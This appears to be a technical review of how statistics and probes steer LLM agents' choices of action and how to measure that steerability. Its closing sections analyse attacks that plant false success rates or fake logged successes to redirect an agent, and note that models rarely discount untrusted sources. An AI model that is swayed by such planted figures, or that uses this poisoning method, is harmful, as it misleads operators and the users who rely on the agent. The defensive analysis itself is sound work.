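Luo and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, to predict which action was better. In Grid, the value of a move was the negative of the shortest remaining distance to the goal on the map seen so far. In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 sampled continuations. They then compared the probe's prediction with the model's choice in the same situation.

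They also tried to make the model use this information. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's own direction had small and inconsistent effects. A second method first learned how hidden states differ when the values of the actions differ. If Δ*v* is a difference in value and Δ*h* the matching difference in hidden state, the method fits a matrix *B* such that

Δ*h* ≈ *B* Δ*v*.

During a task, the probe identifies the better action, and the program adds a multiple of *B* times the desired change in value to the hidden state. The effect was most consistent in the later layers. Neither shuffling the pairs of values and states before fitting *B* nor making random changes of the same size produced the same pattern.

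The table shows how often only the probe or only the model was right, and the results with and without steering. The results are success rates for Grid and average rewards for WebShop.

| Task and model | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Outcome without steering | Outcome with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
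| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

When a model chose badly in Grid, the probe nearly always gave the right answer. Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. One objection is that the probe was trained on the correct values, so it may combine facts that the model never combines. The probe did well even where a detour made straight-line reasoning misleading, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. The steering results are better evidence because they show that changes linked to value can alter what the model does.

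The size of the benefit is less certain, because each Grid comparison used only 100 maps. The program also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement. The probe ranked the right move first in about 98% or more of Grid situations, yet steering raised the smallest model's success rate only to 30%. A program that took the probe's top-ranked move would probably do better, and one that computed shortest paths would not need the probe or the model.

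A probe is less useful for a statistics block. The figures are already in the prompt, so recovering them from the hidden state might show only that the model has read the table. That would still help a developer decide whether to change the table's layout or how the model chooses. Both the probe and the steering need training examples and access to the model's internals, which rules them out for most closed models.

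### Adding past results to the model's odds

An external program can also combine the model's preferences with the record of past results. JitRL, the method in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), does this by changing the model's *logits*, the scores it gives to possible outputs before converting them to probabilities. The model's weights stay the same.

After each task, a language model grades every step. JitRL converts the grades into a return for each action, which counts later rewards as well as immediate ones, and stores it with a short description of the situation. When a similar situation comes up, the program retrieves the closest past cases and calculates three numbers:

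- *V*, the average return over all the retrieved cases
- *Q*(*a*), the average over the cases in which the agent took action *a*
- *A*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) − *V*, the *advantage* of action *a* over the average

It then adds the advantage to the action's original logit *z*(*a*):

*z*′(*a*) = *z*(*a*) + β*A*(*a*).

The constant β sets the weight of the record. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each action's original probability by exp(β*A*(*a*)) and rescales the results to add up to one. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the highest possible value of

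expected advantage − (1/β) × KL(new ‖ original),

where KL is a standard measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. The rule therefore favours actions with good records without moving further from the model's own preferences than the evidence justifies at that β.

Suppose the assistant would answer directly 80% of the time and retrieve 20% of the time. The program finds ten similar past questions, five for each action, with success rates of 40% for Answer directly and 80% for Retrieve. *V* is 0.6, so the advantages are −0.2 and +0.2. If β is 5, the odds of retrieving rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retrieving goes from 20% to 65%. If it had started at 1%, the same record would raise it to only 7%, so a strong prior preference can outweigh the record. A larger β would overcome that preference, but would also make the agent more sensitive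 to chance results in the record.

The rule handles small samples poorly. It gives four successes in five the same weight as 80 in 100, and on two text games the method worked best with 8 to 14 retrieved cases. An action with no similar past case sometimes receives a value slightly above the average, which encourages the agent to try it. Otherwise its value is zero, which counts against it when typical returns are positive.

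The rule can correct scores when a menu's name is misleading. In one example, an agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. It scored the "Catalog" menu 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70, but the reviews were under "Marketing". The adjustment from memory changed the scores to 0.40 for "Catalog" and 1.40 for "Marketing".

Li and colleagues also compared the logit update with a version that retrieved the same memory and put it in the prompt. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's average success rates over five attempts on two sites from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks.

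| Method | Administration site | Reddit-style forum |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Memory in the prompt | 48.4% | 54.6% |
| Memory added to the logits | 52.3% | 57.6% |

The logit update was better on both sites, but the prompt version achieved about 70% of the total gain on the first and 83% on the second. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to models losing track of details in long prompts. It may also be because the logit version used calculated advantages, while the paper describes the prompt version only as adding the same retrieved memory. A prompt that printed the advantages next to the candidate actions might have done better.

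Most of the benefit remained when the agent had not seen the same task before. With memories only from other tasks, JitRL succeeded on 48.4% of administration tasks and 55.0% of forum tasks, compared with 37.0% and 36.4% for an agent without memory. Its lead over an agent with full transcripts in its prompt varied more, from about half a percentage point on the administration site to 11 points on the shopping site.

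When a closed model doesn't reveal its probabilities, JitRL asks it for a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each candidate action and adjusts that score instead. JitRL only reweights the actions the model proposes, so it cannot help if the best action is not among them. Errors by the grading model also carry directly into the advantages.

### Language models compared with bandit rules

When a bandit rule alone decides the next action, the choice no longer depends on the prompt. *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules with a language model that read the recorded outcomes, in a system that improves written instructions for another model.

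In each round, the system tests the current instructions, and an optimiser model revises them by editing them directly, refining a separate draft over several rounds, or writing several versions and testing them against each other. To choose among these strategies, the optimiser reads a history of each one's results. The history covers accepted and rejected revisions, changes in score, cases that were solved before a revision but not after it, and whether gains on a small sample held up on a larger one. The optimiser also reads the tasks that still fail under the current instructions.

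Liu and colleagues report higher scores when the language model chose the strategy than with bandit rules, random choice, a fixed schedule or a single fixed strategy. The differences could be large. On a set of mathematics problems, with Claude Haiku 4.5 following the instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revising them, the adaptive system scored 65.9, compared with 39.3 for direct edits alone and 29.4 for draft refinement alone. The starting instructions also scored 29.4.

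This is good evidence that a language model can make useful choices with per-action statistics in its prompt, but weaker evidence that it uses them better than an algorithm does. A standard bandit rule uses only the scores, while the optimiser was also given the failures. A list of missed cases may be enough to suggest worked examples or a full rewrite, even without past success rates. Giving the optimiser the failures but not the history would separate their effects.

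The task also suits a language model in other ways. Each accepted revision removes some failures and changes which strategy is likely to help next, but standard bandit rules assume that each action's average reward stays the same. The fixed testing budget also limits how many times a rule can try each strategy before it has to rely on the averages.

### Choosing a remedy

Ordinary code is better when the objective is a formula and the same figures apply to every case. A program can compute the scores under the assistant's goal almost instantly and without error, so using the model can only add delay and mistakes. If the choice will recur thousands of times and the success rates are uncertain but fairly stable, a bandit rule such as UCB1 is better than a fixed formula because it keeps gathering evidence about actions that have been tried less often.

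The language model should keep making the choice when the text of a case contains information that the averages leave out, such as whether a question concerns an obscure date. It should also do so when actions change often or have only a few recorded uses, as in *StraTune*. The developer should still fill in every row of the statistics before relying on the model. If the model will build up its own record, the developer should also test an instruction to explore.

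A router can learn such distinctions directly if it is trained on thousands of past cases that include the result of every action. Zhang and colleagues trained RACER on 40,000 comparisons, each judged with and without reasoning. An assistant that has logged only the action it took each time lacks the data for this training, because it has no record of whether the alternatives would have worked. A router must also be retrained when an action is added or an existing action's performance changes.

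JitRL's adjustment suits cases between these, where similar situations recur and the model's own judgement is useful but too strong in places. The developer needs only a modest store of past results and can add new ones immediately. Before adopting it, the developer should compare it with a prompt that includes the same calculated advantages, which is simpler and may work nearly as well.

Outdated statistics are a greater risk when code chooses the action. A model might notice that recently retrieved documents were useless and answer directly, while code would keep retrieving as long as the old success rate favored it. A developer who lets code choose should therefore calculate the statistics from recent uses only, and occasionally run the actions the code isn't choosing to check that their statistics are still accurate.

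## What a shift in choices shows about steerability

If promoting Retrieve in the statistics block raises its share of choices from 40% to 60%, the block can influence the model's choices. To judge how steerable the model is, a tester also needs to know how much further the share could rise, whether the statistics justified a rise of that size, and what else changed. Two benchmarks measure parts of this, one by testing whether models take on personas and the other by testing how they rewrite text. Their methods can be applied to choices between actions, although their scores can't.

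### How far a prompt can move a model

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested 32 traits, such as agreeableness and risk-seeking, in six models from the Llama 3, Granite and Phi-3 families, all now several generations old. For each trait, they listed some principles in the prompt and asked the model whether it would say other statements. They used the yes-or-no answers to build a profile, an estimate of how likely the model was to show the trait.

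Their steerability index for the positive direction is

γ⁺ = [W(base, max⁺) − W(steered, max⁺)] / W(max⁻, max⁺).

max⁺ and max⁻ are the profiles of models that give every answer in the positive and negative direction, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which for narrow distributions is close to the difference between their averages. A model whose score on a trait rises from 0.50 to 0.80 has an index of about 0.3, and one whose score moves in the wrong direction has a negative index.

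Miehling and colleagues conclude that skewed baselines and asymmetry limited the steerability of many models. With no principles in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 0.978 on agreeableness, so principles could raise its score by only about 0.02 but could lower it by almost the whole scale. Because the index divides by the distance between the two extremes rather than by the remaining room, a low positive index for agreeableness shows only that the score had little room to rise. Asymmetry means that a model has room to move in both directions but moves more easily in one. Llama-3-8B's baseline of 0.477 on risk-seeking leaves enough room in both directions to test for this.

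Promoting an action that the assistant already chooses almost every time meets the same limit as steering Llama-3-8B towards agreeableness.

### Accuracy and side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed formulas to measure the reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary and length of the results. With each property scaled from 0 to 1, a text is a point in a four-dimensional space and a request is an arrow from the original text to a target. The steering error is the distance between the target and the rewritten text. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

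miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = sideways movement / distance actually moved

Suppose a user asks for a text to be harder to read by 0.4, with no change in formality, and the model raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The change in difficulty is 0.1 too small, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The text moved about 0.42 in total, so the orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71. Orthogonality measures side effects, and a value near 0.7 means the text changed as much in ways the user didn't request as in the way they did.

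Over 2,048 requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, against 0.770 for random targets, and a median orthogonality of 0.718. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut median miscalibration, one part of the error, from 0.667 to 0.455, but hardly reduced side effects. Some side effects came from properties that usually occur together. Llama-3.3-70B tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read, and its error was higher when a request went against that association (0.535) than when it followed it (0.404).

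More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version with only reading difficulty and formality. The table shows averages, and lower is better in every column.

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
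| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model's low orthogonality is partly misleading, because the model returned the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects. Training on either part of the error alone made the other part worse, so a tester should report both parts.

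### Four measures for choice shares

The *range* of an action is the difference between its highest and lowest choice shares over all the versions of the statistics that the tester tries:

range(*a*) = max π(*a* | *x*, *S*) − min π(*a* | *x*, *S*).

The versions should include extreme figures, such as success rates of 1% and 99%, because a model may ignore a moderate promotion but respond to a large one.

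*Calibration* is how closely the share of choices going to each action matches the share the displayed figures warrant. If the questions give no reason to prefer one action, the warranted share is 100% for the best action. Otherwise, the warranted share of Retrieve is the fraction of questions on which retrieving is best, given both the question and the figures.

*Symmetry* means that demotion works as well as promotion. Edits of equal size are not always a fair test. In the earlier example, raising Retrieve from 78% to 96% makes it the best action, but lowering it by the same 18 points leaves Answer directly the best action, as it already was. A fairer test starts from figures that make the two actions tie. Raising or lowering Retrieve's rate by seven points from there should move its share of choices equally far in opposite directions.

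If the share at the tie is far from 50%, the tester should compare log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), instead of percentages. On that scale, going from 50% to 80% is the same step as going from 80% to about 94%.

*Side effects* are all the other changes. Some are changes in how often the assistant chooses each of the other actions when Retrieve gains. Suppose the assistant answers directly on 50% of questions, retrieves on 40% and asks for clarification on 10%, and a promotion raises Retrieve to 60%. If the other two actions keep their five-to-one ratio, they fall to about 33% and 7%. If they fall to 40% and 0%, the assistant has stopped asking clarifying questions, although nobody edited the figures for either action. That might still be right if retrieving now looks better on exactly the questions that used to need clarification, so a tester should read some of those questions before calling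 the change a fault. Longer reasoning, slower replies and worse answers when the action stays fixed are also side effects.

### A wide range with poor calibration

Suppose the assistant can only answer directly or retrieve, and the block shows 2,000 uses of each. The goal still subtracts 10 points per second, so Answer directly scores 50 and Retrieve scores its success rate minus 39. Retrieve is therefore better when its success rate is above 89%. The choice shares are invented. The last column gives the average points per question that the model loses by not always taking the better action.

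| Displayed rate for Retrieve | Retrieve's score | Warranted share | Model's share | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | 0% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 78% | 39 | 0% | 40% | 4.4 |
| 84% | 45 | 0% | 65% | 3.3 |
| 92% | 53 | 100% | 80% | 0.6 |
| 99% | 60 | 100% | 95% | 0.5 |

This model's share rises by 60 points between 60% and 84%, where it should not move, and by only 15 points between 84% and 92%, where it should switch completely. The 90-point range makes the model look highly steerable because it doesn't show where the shift occurs. A developer who tested only a promotion from 78% to 84% would find a clear 25-point effect, all of it unwarranted. At the true rate of 78%, an assistant that ignored the block and always answered directly would do better than this model.

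### How models respond to a stated accuracy

Calibration is easiest to measure when a prompt reports someone's advice along with how often that adviser is right, because probability theory then gives the correct response. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions that had four options. If a predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, its advice should change the log-odds of the option it names by

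log(3*r* / (1 − *r*)).

At a stated accuracy of 25%, which is chance, the advice is worthless and the change is zero. Below 25%, the model should move away from the named option. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the log-odds of choosing the named option, but it added 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B.

Both models also moved towards the named option when the stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. They could move away from an option when the hint was in words. A professor's opinion that the answer was *not* a given option lowered its log-odds by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. A very low accuracy figure should have had a similar effect, but it didn't. The models may have discounted the description because a predictor that is never right is odd, but that can't explain why they still moved towards the named option at 25%, when the advice was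 worthless.

The results were better on side effects. Guo and colleagues tested ordinary hints, attributed to a professor, a friend or a dog, and found that a hint made the option it named more likely and barely changed the ratios among the other options.

One suggested cause of the poor calibration is training that rewards a model equally for following informative and useless sources. A small artificial network trained this way learned to follow both. This shows that such training can cause poor calibration, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma.

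*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on symmetry. The main model tested, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The experimenters made up the adviser, its answers and its accuracy.

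An ideal chooser is not symmetric in percentages either. If it is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

If the adviser agrees, confidence in the answer should rise to 87.5%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared each change in confidence with the ideal change. When the prompt hid the model's first answer, opposing advice had on average 2.58 times the ideal effect, and supporting advice had 1.095 times the ideal effect. In the example, an ideal chooser would keep its answer after opposing advice, but a fall in confidence 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 27% and make the chooser switch.

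The model switched more often when the stated accuracy was higher. But at a stated 50%, which is chance for two options, it still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above roughly 77%. When the model was shown its own first answer, it switched on 39% of the opposing advice instead of 85%. An agent's prompt usually contains its earlier actions, so a tester who compares promotion with demotion should keep that history the same in both conditions.

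These models are small or old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Li and colleagues also tested three current commercial models in their coin experiments. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted 64 old tosses about as much as 64 new ones, whether the prompt listed the old tosses or only gave totals. GPT-6 Sol weighted the totals 0.55 to 0.73 times as much as the list.

### Control for the operator and for everyone else

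High responsiveness is useful because it lets an operator steer the model by editing a number in the prompt, which takes seconds, needs no access to the model's weights and is easy to undo. This can work even when the model is poorly calibrated. For example, an operator who has measured the shares in the table above can get the model to retrieve on 80% of questions by displaying 92%.

But the 92% figure is false, so the block no longer shows how well Retrieve works, and the model can't respond when the true rate changes. An operator who wants more retrieval can often get it truthfully by changing the stated goal. For example, with the true rates, lowering the penalty from 10 points per second to 5 makes Retrieve the better action. This works only if the model weighs the goal correctly, and a badly calibrated model may respond to the false figure but not to the new penalty.

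The same responsiveness lets anyone who can write to the statistics block redirect the model. In Chan and Mora Jimenez's experiment, false reassigned scores changed the model's proposals in every search, and Kumaran and colleagues' invented accuracy figures changed answers. Good calibration doesn't protect a model either. GPT-6 Astra used its scores consistently in Xu and colleagues' test, and false scores pushed its results below those of random search. A vendor who can edit only a tool's description already has some influence, but the statistics block is more dangerous because a careful model has good reason to trust it.

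An attacker may be able to raise a displayed rate without editing the block directly, by adding fake entries to logging software that counts a tool's own reports of success or ratings from anonymous users. Retrieve has 140 successes in 180 uses, so raising its rate to 89% would take 184 fake successes. If it had 14 successes in 18 uses, 19 would be enough. Rarely used actions are the easiest to promote falsely. A chooser that discounts small samples has some protection against fake entries, but none against someone who can enter any count directly.

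### Whether models discount figures by their source

A model could protect itself by giving less weight to figures from sources it has reason to doubt. Suppose the operator's own records put Retrieve at 78%, and a new block shows 96%. Let *q* be the probability that the new figure is genuine, and assume that a false one carries no information. The best estimate is then

*q* × 96 + (1 − *q*) × 78.

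It exceeds 89% only if *q* is above about 0.61. A model that considers the source should retrieve when the operator's software produced the figure, and answer directly when the figure comes from a vendor whose claims are true half the time.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether models respond to a statement's source alone. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks that required an agent to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. They added one statement to each prompt and labelled it as either a trusted current record or an untrusted external note. In one task, the right action was to exchange items, and the added statement called for cancelling the order. A rule in the prompt specified which kinds of source could decide the action.

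The untrusted label reduced the effect of a competing statement by a little under half, although under the rule untrusted notes should have had no effect. The competing statement lowered the log-odds score of the right action by 2.079 with the trusted label and by 1.098 with the untrusted one. Statements that supported the right action raised its score by 0.448 with the trusted label and had almost no effect with the untrusted one.

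Most of these changes were too small to alter what the models did. Switching the label changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. For competing statements, the untrusted label corrected a wrong choice in 4.0% of cases and made a right choice wrong in 1.2%, so it helped on balance.

Liao and colleagues also tested the models with and without the rule about sources. When the competing statement was untrusted, the models made errors in 14.9% of cases without the rule and 9.5% with it. Mistral-Small's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's stayed at around 28%. With the rule, the models also made fewer errors when the competing statement had the trusted label, and switching the label changed their actions about as often as it did without the rule, so the rule did not make them better at telling sources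 apart.

An untrusted record can also affect a model's choice only when better evidence is missing. In one task, a passenger asked for two bags, and an outdated preference in the prompt listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the passenger's request, the model chose four, and when they removed the outdated preference as well, it chose two again. This pattern occurred in 2.4% of their comparisons. It is a reason to repeat the test of a false row in a statistics block with one of the true rows removed.

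The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in practice. The statements were not success rates, the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, and the source was only a label in the text.

Li and colleagues gave models something closer to statistics, a source's report of a coin's chance of heads along with how often the source's earlier reports had been accurate. An ideal observer would discount an unreliable report from the start and abandon it once new tosses contradicted it. Of the six models they examined most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both.

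Models revised a number less readily when the prompt told them to assume it than when the prompt reported it. Li and colleagues found that no model revised an assumed probability when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, although four did when asked about the next toss. Someone who can write "assume that Retrieve succeeds 96% of the time" in the prompt may therefore have a more lasting effect than someone who can only change a number in the log.

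Warnings about a source only partly reduced its influence in Guo and colleagues' experiments. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.44 on average, compared with at least 2 for a hint from the user's dog. An option that started at 50% would rise to about 61% with the first hint and to at least 88% with the second. When they placed hints in a mock retrieved document, an explicit warning not to trust the document lowered the effect by one to two log-odds units but did not remove it.

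A model tended to follow the malicious hint on the same questions where it followed ordinary hints most, with moderate correlations of 0.48 and 0.55. A tester could therefore use harmless hints to find the questions where false figures would probably do the most damage.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what influenced its choice. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) report that a model can examine a suggested answer, explicitly reject it, and still let it determine the final answer. They also found that suggestions are more persuasive when the model already leans towards them. If the same holds for actions, a false promotion will work best on an action the model favours out of habit, and a model that calls the figures suspicious in its reasoning may still be influenced by them.

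Labels and warnings are therefore too weak to be the main defence. The operator's code should calculate the figures from logs that tools and users cannot edit, and ordinary access controls should keep everyone else from writing to the block. A tester can measure how much protection the model adds by showing it the same false promotion twice, once as the operator's log and once as the vendor's claim, and comparing the choice shares.
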